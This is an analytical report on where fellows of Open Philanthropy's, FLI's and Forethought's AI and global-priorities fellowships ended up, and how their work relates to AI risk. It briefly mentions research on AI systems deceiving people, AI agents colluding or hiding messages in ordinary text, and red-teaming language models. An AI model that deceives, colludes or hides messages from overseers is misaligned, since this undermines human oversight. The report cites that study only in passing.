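Gauthier is the clearest case of someone who stayed in academia without staying close to work on AI risk. He joined a neuroscience lab in San Francisco in September 2023 and uses computational models to explain how people understand speech and what their brains do as they listen. His web page still has the news of his fellowship, where he wrote that he and Open Philanthropy would collaborate to support more interpretable and robust language systems and to discuss short-term and long-term risks from AI. Some of his later papers test language models.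 One from 2023 found that models' judgements about whether a sentence is grammatical can change depending on the sentences before it. But he describes his research as being about human language, as he did when he applied for the fellowship.

Fong's research is closer to the fellowship's subject. She works on explaining what AI models have learned and on designing models that are interpretable from the start, according to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*, and she also teaches introductory courses. As a lecturer, she may have less time for research and fewer PhD students than an assistant professor, but she meets far more undergraduates. Her post and Raghunathan's are counted equally, which is fine for recording who stayed in academia but misleading for anyone estimating how much research the programme produced.

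### Inside AI companies

The two 2018 fellows who went to large AI companies are both at OpenAI and have worked on making its models more capable. As of April 2025, Janner described his work as large-scale language modelling, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ChatGPT. He was an incoming PhD student at Berkeley when he won the fellowship, so Open Philanthropy could have funded his whole doctorate.

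Brown is probably the most influential of the 12. After his PhD he worked at Meta, where he helped develop CICERO, the first AI to reach human level at the strategy game Diplomacy. At OpenAI he helped create o1, a reasoning model. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) explained that earlier progress came mainly from training on more data with more computing power, whereas a reasoning model also uses more computing power when it answers a question. He also described a 2015 poker contest in which his team's program lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. He was already working on strategic reasoning when Open Philanthropy chose him, and his later work follows on from that.

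Brown does talk publicly about risk. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed him that September about AI systems that improve themselves, and about how anyone would know that models were aligned before starting that process. Open Philanthropy sought this kind of thinking under its broad mandate. But the purpose code describes a person's main work, so the interview doesn't change his code.

In November 2026 Brown, one of the best-known fellows, advised promising students to join AI labs before finishing their degrees, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. His reason was that people hired before completing their degrees had done exceptionally well. That is partly a selection effect, because a lab will only hire someone without a degree if they already look exceptional. Still, his advice conflicts with the idea of a PhD fellowship, because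 a funder that pays for five years of doctoral study is betting that students will stay for most of them.

Other fellows took safety roles at these companies. Ethan Perez (2020 class) went to Anthropic to do alignment research, and Collin Burns (2021 class) worked at OpenAI on how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Neither is in the count, which covers only people whose current posts were checked. Without them, the examples of Brown and Janner would give the impression that all the fellows who joined AI companies went to build stronger models.

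### Is a fellow who builds stronger models a success?

Open Philanthropy's mandate is broad enough that a fellow who sincerely concludes they can contribute most by building useful AI at a company that takes the risks seriously could fairly claim to have followed it. Its staff wrote in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* that they thought advanced AI would most likely lead to "significant improvements in human well-being", though they also saw significant risks.

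The staff also knew the fellows' research interests when they chose them. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Aidan Gomez as working on ways to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Cody Coleman, a 2020 fellow, wanted to reduce the cost of producing state-of-the-art models. Jared Quincy Davis, a 2021 fellow, was motivated by AI's potential to speed up technological progress, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*. If these fellows went on to build AI, that would not mean they had drifted away from safety.

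Brown and Janner would, however, be bad outcomes by the standards of FLI, which has rules on research topics and a pledge about jobs at AI companies that covers even safety teams. Perez would be a doubtful outcome at best.

Much of the disagreement is about how much difference one more talented researcher makes. If a company would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the fellow has little effect on the speed of progress, and having someone there who has thought about the risks may matter more. This argument works better for Janner, who joined a large team, than for Brown, who had a rare speciality and whose work led to a new way to improve models. The funder also can't count Brown's success as much of an achievement for the fellowship without accepting that he probably sped up progress, because both depend on his being hard to replace.

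The other main question is whether stronger models make the problem easier or harder. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps that researchers can read for signs of bad intentions, and capable models can help with safety research itself. In the description of a talk at Stanford, Brown (2025) emphasised their potential to help scientists in general. But progress on these models also shortens the time available to learn how to control them. Someone who expects alignment to take decades will weigh the lost time much more heavily than someone who thinks alignment research needs advanced models to work on. A count of fellows can't settle that disagreement, and the purpose scale has no value for work that might increase risk. Brown's work on reasoning models and Gauthier's on speech therefore both count as "neither", though hardly anyone worried about AI would consider them equivalent.

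### Founders and safety non-profits

Adebayo finished his PhD at MIT in 2022 and co-founded Guide Labs. He argues that the usual approach to interpretability, training a model first and then trying to reverse-engineer it, has produced plausible-looking explanations but not systems that people can reliably steer. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; revised March 2026) proposes building models to be understandable from the start. MIT News picked up a TechCrunch report on the company's language model, which can trace every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces back to its training data.

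Fong studies the same problem at Princeton, so their different codes need some explanation. Adebayo opens his essay with progress towards superintelligence and presents his models as a response to AI that is becoming more capable and more opaque, while Fong describes a research area. If their work is equally useful for reducing risk, the codes "risk-relevant" and "adjacent" reflect only how they write about it. As a founder, Adebayo also has an obvious reason to make his product sound important.

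A founder can have a much larger effect than an employee, because the company's purpose determines what everyone else there works on. Other developers might copy Guide Labs' approach if its models performed as well as ordinary ones, but they would have little commercial reason to if its models performed worse.

Several fellows outside the count also started organisations. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Coleman co-founded Coactive AI, whose software helps companies search and analyse images and video, and Davis founded Foundry, a cloud computing company for AI. Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, and Adam Gleave, from the 2022 class, each co-founded an AI safety non-profit, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI respectively.

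A count of professors could miss Hendrycks and Gleave, who each set up an organisation that employs other people to work on risk. This is similar to the last step in the academic chain, where a new professor takes on students. A non-profit can do this faster because it can hire people who already have the skills, and its staff don't need to produce a thesis. But it depends more on continued donations, and it can't award the degrees its staff would need to become professors. These two may be among the programme's best results if the funder mainly wanted better outcomes from AI, but they would look more like losses if it wanted to establish AI safety as an academic subject.

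### Early and late classes

A larger share of the last class already wanted to work on AI safety before Open Philanthropy funded them. The announcements of the first four classes explicitly describe three of the 30 fellows (Smitha Milli, Hendrycks and Burns) as wanting to make AI safe or align it with human values. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* describes seven of 11 that way. A looser test would add a few people from the earlier classes, such as Tan Zhi-Xuan, who was working on how a machine could infer human goals, but the increase in 2022 would still be large.

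None of those ten people is among the 12 whose posts have been checked. The count therefore leaves out the fellows most likely to be doing risk-relevant work, so its figure of 27% is probably too low for the programme as a whole. It is hard to guess by how much, since students can drop their plans to work on alignment or take it up later without having planned to.

The change in 2022 owes a lot to FLI. Five of the seven were the fellows whose cost it shared:

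- Cynthia Chen was about to start at ETH Zurich. She wanted to align AI with human preferences in situations where mistakes are costly and people give the system little feedback.
- Erik Jenner was an incoming student at Berkeley, looking for alignment methods that could work for arbitrarily powerful AI.
- Johannes Treutlein was also about to start at Berkeley. He was investigating whether a model can learn objectives that still hold in situations unlike its training.
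- Usman Anwar was a student at Cambridge who studied how people could communicate complicated or changing preferences to an AI system.
- Zhijing Jin, at the Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich, used methods for identifying cause and effect to make language models more robust and easier to explain.

Of the other six members of the class, only Cassidy Laidlaw and Lauro Langosco stated such an aim. That is two in six, compared with one in ten for the earlier classes, so something besides FLI's involvement may have changed, but the numbers are tiny. By 2022 more students were also applying to PhD programmes with alignment already in mind, which would have changed the applicant pool for any funder.

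The classes are also hard to compare because the 2018 fellows have had more than eight years since their award, while the 2022 fellows have had less than five. Liu took about five years to go from the fellowship to a faculty post, and Simchowitz took more than five and a half. At the same pace, the 2022 fellows would get their first faculty posts in 2027. Chen, Jenner and Treutlein were due to start their PhDs in 2022, so a five-year doctorate would also end in 2027. Gleave is the exception, because he was far enough into his PhD to be ready to start an organisation soon after the award.

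A low number of professors from the 2022 class at the end of 2026 would therefore mean very little. Early departures would be more informative. A student who leaves a funded PhD after three years for a safety team at an AI company has decided that the work is more urgent, or better done, outside a university. The two funders split the cost of the five shared fellows equally, but they could judge the same decision to leave in opposite ways.

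## Where did the Future of Life Institute's fellows go?

Of the 26 people who have held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), at least two are now professors, one works at a company that studies how AI models work internally, and one is a postdoc funded by FLI. Searches for two other postdocs found no current job. Nobody looked up the remaining 20 for this count.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the names by class. A dagger marks the five people whose cost it shared with Open Philanthropy.

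| Class | Technical PhD fellows | Postdocs | US-China governance PhD fellows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Usman Anwar†, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen†, Erik Jenner†, Zhijing Jin†, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan, Johannes Treutlein† | Nisan Stiennon | None |
| 2023 | Caspar Oesterheld, Kayo Yin | Peter S. Park | None |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey, Angira Sharma | Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Nandi Schoots | None |
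| 2025 | Samyak Jain, Jared Moore | None | Kayla Blomquist, John Ferguson, Ruofei Wang |
| 2026 | Yawen Duan, Lisa Thiergart, Joie Zhang | None | Oskar Galeev, Kristy Loke |

All 20 untraced people are PhD fellows, and even the 2022 awards run until 2027, so most of them are probably still students. The count doesn't record them as still studying, though, because FLI's list is an unreliable guide to where people are now. It shows Jin's new job in Toronto but still has Casper at MIT, which he has left. A fellow who quit a PhD for a company last year could easily still be listed as a student.

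| Fellow | Award | Latest post | Purpose of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stephen Casper | PhD, 2022 | Assistant professor, Harvard Kennedy School | Risk-relevant |
| Zhijing Jin | PhD, 2022 | Assistant professor, University of Toronto | Risk-relevant |
| Nisan Stiennon | Postdoc, 2022 | Not found | Not found |
| Peter S. Park | Postdoc, 2023 | Not found | Not found |
| Ekdeep Singh Lubana | Postdoc, 2024 | Goodfire, an AI company | Risk-relevant |
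| Nandi Schoots | Postdoc, 2024 | Postdoc, University of Oxford | Risk-relevant |

All four FLI fellows with a known post do risk-relevant work, compared with three of the 11 Open Phil AI fellows. But FLI only funds research that fits its definition of AI existential safety, so this mostly reflects whom it chose. The four also aren't a random sample. Jin is in the table only because FLI added her new title to its list, and a funder is more likely to do that for a professorship than for a job at a company it disapproves of. Between four and all 26 fellows could be in risk-relevant work, depending on what the other 22 are doing.

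Some of the codes are also generous. FLI lists 11 papers by Jin's group under "AI Safety Papers", but they include a study of content moderation in different countries and another of political bias in language models, both of which are hard to connect to existential catastrophe. Under a stricter standard, only Casper might count.

### Casper's move into policy

FLI has rarely given applicant numbers, but it did for its first class. Jones (2022) reported in the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that an external panel of 25 academics chose nine people from almost 100 applications for the PhD and postdoctoral awards together. That is a little over 9%, several times Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate. Few students in 2022 had a plan for research on existential safety, and the rest had no reason to apply, so the higher rate doesn't imply that FLI's fellows were weaker.

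Casper, one of the nine, worked on interpretable and robust AI and did his PhD at MIT under Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In 2023 he was the first author of a paper on red-teaming language models, or searching for ways to make them misbehave. He also led a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. Chen and Anwar, from the same FLI class, were among his co-authors.

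The second paper is the kind of collaboration a fellowship cohort is supposed to produce, but it is weak evidence that this cohort led to it, since Casper and Chen had both spent time at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and could have met through the center.

By April 2025, Casper was describing his field as technical AI governance, according to *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. FLI was still supporting him, and he was a research resident at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). He then finished his PhD and became an assistant professor of public policy, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. Shapira, who interviewed him before he started, described the job as a new tenure-track post focused on AI safeguards and governance.

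Casper went from the fellowship to a faculty post in about four years, somewhat faster than Lydia Liu did after her Open Phil award. He had already started training others before he got the job. The Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper* lists him as leading a research stream at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He has also written for the International AI Safety Report.

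He doesn't fit the six-step chain perfectly, because he has ended up in a school of public policy. He is also an affiliate of Harvard's engineering school, so he may be able to work with technical PhD students there, but his own students may mostly become policy specialists. That would be a loss if FLI wanted more machine learning professors rather than more people who can tell governments which safeguards work. FLI defines its subject in technical terms, but its aim is to reduce existential risk, so it should probably be happy with him.

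### The four postdocs

Stiennon's three-year award would have ended in 2025 and Park's in 2026, assuming FLI renewed both each year. They are the only two postdocs who have had to choose what to do next, and their choices are unknown.

Nisan Stiennon had worked in industry long before his fellowship. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Nisan Stiennon*, he finished a PhD in mathematics in 2013, worked on YouTube's recommendation system at Google, and joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2018. There he used human feedback to train models, including GPT-3, to summarise articles and whole books. By 2021 he had moved to game theory and theoretical computer science with money from another funder, the Center on Long-Term Risk.

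FLI then paid for him to work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason and make decisions. He was particularly interested in how people and machines might cooperate, compete and bargain. He had already left industry, so the award didn't prompt that move, but it may have let him continue theoretical work that a company would have had little reason to support.

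After a PhD at Harvard, Peter S. Park went to MIT to work with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI. Park asks whether people will regret handing decisions over to highly autonomous AI, and whether they could reverse that choice (Future of Life Institute, *Dr. Peter S. Park*). *AI Deception* (Park and O'Gara, 2023) summarises a survey of examples of deception by AI systems, the risks it creates and possible responses.

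He also co-founded a non-profit, StakeOut.AI, with Harry Luk and a third person. It closed in February 2024 because no grantmaker would fund it, according to *Podcast interview series featuring Dr. Peter Park*. Two of Open Philanthropy's fellows, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, founded safety non-profits that survived. A count of fellows' current posts will miss founders whose organisations closed, as Park's did, which makes founding an organisation look safer than it is.

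Ekdeep Singh Lubana left the University of Michigan after finishing his PhD there in 2024. He had studied why frameworks for regulating AI risk might fail. For instance, a model might suddenly gain an ability that nobody had tested for, or a fix applied after training might not remove the underlying problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's page on him, he planned to spend the fellowship at Harvard's Center for Brain Science, working on ways to evaluate models, predict their capabilities as agents, and monitor risk by examining their internal mechanisms.

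Ekdeep Singh's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, now lists his affiliation as Goodfire. A MATS profile of Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, describes the company as an AI interpretability startup. Singh's profile is undated, but he could still have had at least a year of FLI funding left when he joined, since a full award from 2024 would run to 2027.

Lubana's code is based on the overlap between his research plan and Goodfire's business. If the company mainly sells interpretability as a way to build better products, "adjacent" would be a fairer code. Either way, he could work on much the same problem at a company as he had at a university.

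Nandi Schoots is in Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute's *Nandi Schoots* describes her focus as using the science of deep learning to control models before and during training. Her interests include how to stop AI agents from colluding or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. She counts as having an academic post, but the institute is paying for it, so it isn't yet an outcome of the fellowship.

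Her purpose code also depends on the source. In MATS's *Nandi Schoots*, she writes that she hopes to find natural laws that make very specific predictions, and that in the meantime she works on projects that have "piqued my interest". On that description alone, she would count as adjacent at best. But she was one of the main organisers of the first AI Safety Camp, which makes FLI's account more believable.

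### The pledge about AI companies

Fellows agree to donate half their pay to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years. Before agreeing, they confirm that they know FLI's view that such a move is "a net negative for humanity". The donations are monthly and include half of any bonuses or stock options. The fellow and FLI must agree on the charity.

FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI only as examples, so other companies could qualify. A company that raced to build artificial general intelligence but pushed for "strong binding AI regulation" presumably would not qualify. Goodfire doesn't appear to qualify either, because it studies models and FLI is concerned about companies racing to build the most powerful ones.

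The pledge is therefore more than information, but it isn't a ban. FLI's published terms include no penalty for breaking it and no way to check whether fellows keep it. A fellow who keeps it can still do well financially. If a postdoc earning $80,000 a year took a job paying $400,000 (a made-up figure), they would give away $200,000 a year and still have $120,000 more than before, ignoring tax, compared with $320,000 more without the pledge.

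The two-year limit might lead a fellow determined to join one of these companies to spend two years somewhere else first. FLI gives no end date for the donations, so under a literal reading, someone who joins after 23 months owes half their pay for as long as they stay, while someone who joins after 25 months owes nothing. It is also unclear what happens to a student who drops out of the PhD, since the two years run from "completing" the fellowship.

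FLI seems to have chosen most of its fellows before it added the condition that fellows pledge to give away half their salary. Chen and Jin, two of the 2022 fellows, didn't mention the pledge when they encouraged people to apply in October 2022. mmfli's notice for the autumn 2023 round, *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, didn't mention it either. Both notices covered details as small as refunds for application fees, so they are unlikely to have left it out. The pledge was on FLI's website by November 2025.

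That leaves a gap of two years. The classes of 2022, 2023 and 2024 probably never agreed to the pledge, the class of 2025 may or may not have, and the class of 2026 probably did. The pledge therefore applies at most to the five technical PhD fellows in the classes of 2025 and 2026, and to none of the four postdocs.

None of the four fellows with a known post works for a company on FLI's list, but the posts of 22 others are unknown, so this is little evidence that fellows have avoided those companies. Stiennon worked at OpenAI before his award, but the pledge covers only moves to a company after an award. Any fellow from the first three classes who joined one of the companies probably broke no promise.

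### Should a safety funder discourage these jobs?

FLI thinks that companies are developing frontier AI in an "unsafe and unaccountable manner", as it says at the foot of its *Past Volunteers* page and others. If that is right, a doctorate worth at least $210,000 before tuition could end up subsidizing recruitment at one of these companies, since a charity that objects to the company's conduct would have paid to train its new researcher.

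FLI also has a reason that applies even to fellows who never take these jobs. Students who hope to work at a company may hesitate to criticise it while still at university, and a fellow who expects to give away half the salary has less to lose by speaking up. Casper's April 2025 essay "Smokescreen", listed in AI Frontiers' profile *Stephen Casper*, compares companies' influence over AI research with the tobacco industry's behaviour and argues that it gets in the way of sensible policy. The essay supports FLI's worry about independence, though it concerns research and policy more than where individual students should work.

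However, much safety research happens inside the companies on the list. The Open Phil fellows Ethan Perez and Collin Burns both took such jobs. Researchers there can study a model before its release and sometimes change how the company trains it, which a university group usually can't. If people who care about existential risk stay away, the companies will presumably still build the models, but with safety teams that care less about that risk.

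Researchers also take their skills with them when they change jobs. McGrath worked on interpretability at DeepMind from 2019 to 2023 before co-founding Goodfire, where Lubana now works. Under FLI's rule, a fellow who followed McGrath's path would have to give away half of their pay at DeepMind, even if they left after a few years to start a company FLI didn't object to.

FLI could reply that safety work makes AI products easier to sell and so helps pay for the race. Human feedback, for example, makes models both better behaved and more useful to customers. FLI is right to keep people away if a company without its safety staff would have to slow down, but the pledge does harm if the company would carry on and take more risks. The second seems more likely for any single fellow, since one person's absence won't slow down a large company. FLI's position makes more sense as an attempt to change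 what a whole field considers respectable, but five people are too few for that.

An exemption for safety teams would address most of the objections but would be hard to enforce, because companies decide which teams to call safety teams and employees can change teams after they join. FLI would have to judge each job individually, which might be practical for a programme this small.

The pledge reflects FLI's views more than those of Vitalik Buterin, the donor whose name is on the fellowship. Buterin has since said that his donation doesn't mean he agrees with FLI's current political stance on AI, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. He worries that big political campaigns about AI safety could have authoritarian results or provoke a backlash. He was talking about campaigns, not fellows' jobs, but one of the pledge's criteria for companies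 is whether they push for regulation.

### "A deep and lasting impact"

When FLI announced in 2026 that it was pausing applications, it said that its fellows had "gone on to make a deep and lasting impact". In *Fellowships*, FLI describes this impact as research, jobs at leading institutions and a stronger supply of talent, but it gives no figures for any of these.

The Future of Life Institute's published record of results is patchy. For the technical PhD programme, FLI lists 15 papers, 11 of them from Jin's group, and credits only five of the 17 fellows. For the postdocs, it has "No results to show yet". That is out of date, given Park's survey and the 49 publications listed in ML Anthology's *Lubana, Ekdeep Singh*. Many of those 49 may predate the fellowship, but several are from 2025, including one on a method for detecting high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity. So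 the record understates what the fellows have produced, and FLI's claim can't rest on it.

Casper and Jin are both at leading institutions. Casper also adds to the supply of talent by mentoring at MATS, and any students he and Jin take on could add more. These are good results for a class of eight PhD fellows at this stage, but it is too early to call them "lasting" because none of the five-year PhD awards has run its full length.

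FLI's claim also covers the governance programme, where it is even more premature. FLI named the first three fellows in the class of 2025, so their awards could run until about 2030. Oxford Internet Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* describes one of the dissertations, presumably Blomquist's, since she is the only one of the five at Oxford. The dissertation examines how the United States, China and other countries use AI to gain status and legitimacy. The findings could matter for preventing a race, because countries that compete partly for prestige may not be satisfied by an agreement that only addresses their security. But the thesis is unfinished, and any effect on either government is a long way off.

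FLI could answer much of this itself. It renews each postdoc's funding every year based on a progress report, so it should know what Stiennon and Park did with their fellowships, and it could ask all 26 fellows where they work now.

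## Where did the global priorities fellows go?

The Forethought Foundation's two public lists of Global Priorities Fellows name 51 people. Of the nine whose current posts are known, six work at universities and three at non-profits. A search for a tenth, Danny Bressler, found nothing more recent than his time on the job market in 2024–25. Nobody looked up the other 41 for this count.

| Discipline | Fellows | Academic post | Non-profit | Not found | Not traced | Risk-relevant | Adjacent | Neither |
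| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy | 19 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Economics | 29 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 41 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Three of the nine do risk-relevant work, or seven if adjacent work counts. Depending on what the other 42 are doing, the number doing risk-relevant work could be from 3 to 45 of the 51 (6% to 88%).

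### Gaps in the lists

The Forethought Foundation's list for 2019 includes only the 14 fellows who came back for 2020. It leaves out anyone who took the £5,000, spent a year on the subject and lost interest, so it probably makes the first class look more committed than it was. Five of the 14 are untraced: Nicolas Cerkez, Lisa Ho, Maximilian Negele, Nicholas Otis and Signe Savén. When they won the award, their interests ranged from anti-poverty programmes (Cerkez) to longtermism itself (Savén), so tracing them could change the results in either direction.

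The 2022 list includes all 37 members of the class, but only Basil Halperin is in the count, and one economist from MIT can't represent the other 36. The fellows were also at very different stages. The Forethought Foundation described six as first-year or incoming doctoral students, some of whom probably haven't finished, while John Sturm was already in his sixth year at MIT.

Searches found no list of the people who joined in 2020, of the 2021 class, or of the fellows who spent June 2023 in Oxford. (GPI ran no programme in 2024, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *The Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*.) At least one fellow, Fırat Akova, is missing from the public lists of fellows. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists him as a Global Priorities Fellow with a 2021 doctorate from Warwick. He either belonged to one of the classes with no public list or held the award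 in 2019 and didn't return.

In its report on 2020–21, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) wrote that it had no agreed quantitative measures of its progress and relied on "crude indicators" such as the number of papers its researchers published. It started designing better measures in 2021 but paused when its research manager resigned. GPI might have kept better records if that project had gone ahead. It was also aiming to influence the state of the world in about fifty years. By that standard, seven years is too early to judge anyone's career, but it's long enough to see who is still in a position to contribute.

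### What the codes miss

| Fellow | Class | Latest post | Purpose of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hayden Wilkinson | 2019 | Lecturer, University of Western Australia | Adjacent |
| Petra Kosonen | 2019 | Postdoc, Stockholm University | Risk-relevant |
| Tyler John | 2019 | Senior AI program officer, Effective Institutions Project | Risk-relevant |
| Philip Trammell | 2019 | Senior researcher, Epoch AI; also research scholar, Stanford University | Adjacent |
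| Zach Freitas-Groff | 2019 | AI programme officer, Longview Philanthropy | Risk-relevant |
| Zoë Hitzig | 2019 | Junior fellow, Harvard Society of Fellows | Adjacent |
| Brian Jabarian | 2019 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University (due to start September 2026) | Neither |
| Ben Grodeck | 2019 | Purdue University, title unknown | Neither |
| Danny Bressler | 2019 | Not found | Not found |
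| Basil Halperin | 2022 | Assistant professor, University of Virginia (due to start autumn 2025) | Adjacent |

The purpose scale suits the AI fellowships better than this one. GPI wanted academics to work on how to do the most good, and someone can do that for a whole career without presenting any of it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. Wilkinson scores "adjacent" even though he works on the kind of question GPI existed to study, while John scores "risk-relevant" although he has left academic research.

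Between two and five of the nine meet GPI's own standard of doing academic work on global priorities. Only Wilkinson and Kosonen clearly do. Trammell and Halperin also do if the economics of advanced AI counts, as it did on GPI's research agenda, and Grodeck might because he studies charitable giving.

### Two philosophers who stayed

As a student, Wilkinson asked whether longtermism still holds if the universe is infinite. If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, the total is still infinite after we save a million more, so we can't show that saving them was better than doing nothing by adding up value. A longtermist needs another way to compare outcomes, one that works even though we don't know most of our actions' distant effects.

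GPI hired Wilkinson in August 2021, in the same round as two other philosophy postdocs, Adam Bales and Timothy Williamson. He is now a lecturer in Perth, roughly equivalent to an assistant professor in the United States, and describes his field as normative ethics and decision theory.

Of the ten people looked up, he has followed the funders' intended path most closely. He held the fellowship during his PhD, took a research job on the same questions, and now has a post in which he could supervise students. But the fellowship played only a small part in this. Several years of full-time employment at GPI surely did more for his publication record than the fellowship's £5,000 a year, and he already had a suitable thesis topic and a Fulbright scholarship to Princeton when the Forethought Foundation published his profile.

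Kosonen wrote her Oxford thesis on tiny probabilities of vast value. Suppose one donation is certain to save 1,000 lives, and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a quadrillion people in the far future. The expected value of the second is a million lives (10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁶), so anyone who simply maximises expected value must choose it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Many arguments for longtermism have this structure, and Kosonen examines whether we should accept them.

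She then joined the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Petra Kosonen*, she is now a postdoc in Stockholm on a project about catastrophic risks. Her code depends on that project. If her next one were about population ethics, her code would change to "adjacent" even if her interests hadn't changed much. Her position is also less secure than Wilkinson's, because a postdoc ends after a few years.

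### Four economists in or near universities

In 2019 Trammell was studying whether philanthropists could influence the far future by setting up trusts that grow for centuries before spending anything. Compound interest makes this appealing, since £1,000 earning a 5% real return becomes about £17 million in 200 years. The trust, the legal system that protects it and the donor's intentions would also have to last that long.

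Philip Trammell went from his Oxford doctorate and GPI to a postdoc at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, according to Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell*. He is still a research scholar there and is now also a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. His 2026 reports, listed on Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell*, are about much shorter timescales than his trusts. One is about what could slow progress if AI systems supplied millions of virtual researchers, such as a possible limit to how far anyone can divide up the research, coordinate it and combine the results. Another sorts proposals for sharing wealth if machines could do most of the work.

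Trammell is the hardest of the nine to classify. He counts as "non-profit" because Epoch AI appears to be his main job, but counting him at Stanford would raise the number of academics to seven. He counts as "adjacent" because he presents his subject as growth and AI. A reader who thinks the danger of an intelligence explosion depends largely on its speed could reasonably call the same work risk-relevant.

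After his PhD at MIT, Halperin also went to the Digital Economy Lab as a postdoc. According to Equitable Growth's page *Basil Halperin*, he would join the University of Virginia in autumn 2025. He would count as an academic even if the move fell through, because the postdoc is also an academic post. He works on monetary economics, growth and AI, so he is "adjacent" for the same reason as Trammell.

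The Forethought Foundation may not be the reason two of its fellows ended up at the same Stanford lab. Few places hire economists to study growth and advanced AI, so two people with those interests could easily have ended up at the same one without any help. They also held their fellowships three years apart. There was a connection, though, since Trammell works at the lab with the economist Chad Jones, who gave GPI's annual economics lecture in 2021 and later became a GPI research affiliate.

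Jabarian and Grodeck took more ordinary academic paths. Jabarian was due to start on the tenure track at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College in September 2026 and to be affiliated with the university's School of Computer Science. He studies the practical effects of AI, including AI-run job interviews and the detection of AI-written text. This research is closer to the economics of work than to the study of the long-term future, though it could generously be called adjacent to longtermism.

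Grodeck studies why people give to charity and cooperate, with a side interest in population ethics. He described similar interests to the Forethought Foundation in 2019, but at that time he also hoped to find institutions that would bring about good outcomes in both the present and the long-term future. He still introduces himself as a former Global Priorities Fellow, though the long-term future is not his main subject.

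### The grantmakers

John's dissertation at Rutgers argued that future people have the same political standing as people alive today, including a right to vote. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Tyler John*, he then led grantmaking on the governance of AI and other new technologies at Longview, which advises donors. He now manages a fund for the transition to artificial general intelligence at the Effective Institutions Project. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists the fund's priorities, which include alignment research, ways to check that countries comply with AI treaties, and protection against pandemics engineered with AI's help.

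Freitas-Groff joined Longview after a PhD in economics at Stanford, where he studied the economics of animal welfare and how policies affect future generations. He investigates possible AI grants, focusing on digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own) and AI governance in the European Union. Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff* lists the Forethought Foundation as one of three organisations that supported him during the PhD. Another was the US National Science Foundation, so he probably would have finished without the £5,000.

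Whether these two are successes depends on how one reads GPI's plans. GPI wanted to establish an academic field, and neither man is now in a university department where he could supervise doctoral students. But in its 2020–21 report, GPI also worried about becoming too "ivory-tower", and said that several of its main routes to impact depended on the effective altruism community using its ideas. Someone who has studied what we owe to future generations and then decides where AI grants go is using those ideas very directly.

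The better objection is that the academic training may not matter much in these jobs. None of John's listed priorities depends on whether future people deserve a vote, and a grantmaker with a background in computer security might judge treaty verification better than a political philosopher. Freitas-Groff's training is more relevant to his job, since working out which digital minds could be harmed, and how much that would matter, resembles his doctoral work on animal welfare.

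### An AI company and the White House

Hitzig was a theorist of public goods and social insurance when she won the fellowship. She finished her PhD at Harvard in 2023 and went to OpenAI, where she spent two years helping to shape safety policies and how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026 because the company was introducing advertising in ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she doubts that the company still wants to answer the larger questions AI raises for society, though she doesn't object to advertising itself.

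By June 2026, the Berkman Klein Center's page *Zoe Hitzig* listed her as a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows. In January, the table would have counted her under "AI company" instead of as an academic. Her return also shows that a move to industry isn't necessarily permanent. Her two years in industry may even have made her more useful as an academic, because few economists have seen from the inside how an AI company weighs safety against revenue.

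Hitzig gave a talk at Harvard in April about AI and the concentration of power. Preventing such concentration is a priority of John's fund, so her work could become risk-relevant. She counts as adjacent for now because her research profile covers privacy, transparency and algorithms in markets.

Bressler is the only one of the ten known to have worked in government, and he did so midway through his PhD. He was the climate staff economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2021–22, according to Columbia University's *Raymond Daniel Bressler*. When he applied for jobs in 2024–25, he described his research as environmental and public economics, plus work on how countries can cooperate against global risks. In 2019 he had also listed conflict and technologies with both civilian and military uses. A count of final jobs would leave out the White House post, though a year there could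 have affected policy more than several years of papers.

### Is six out of nine a lot?

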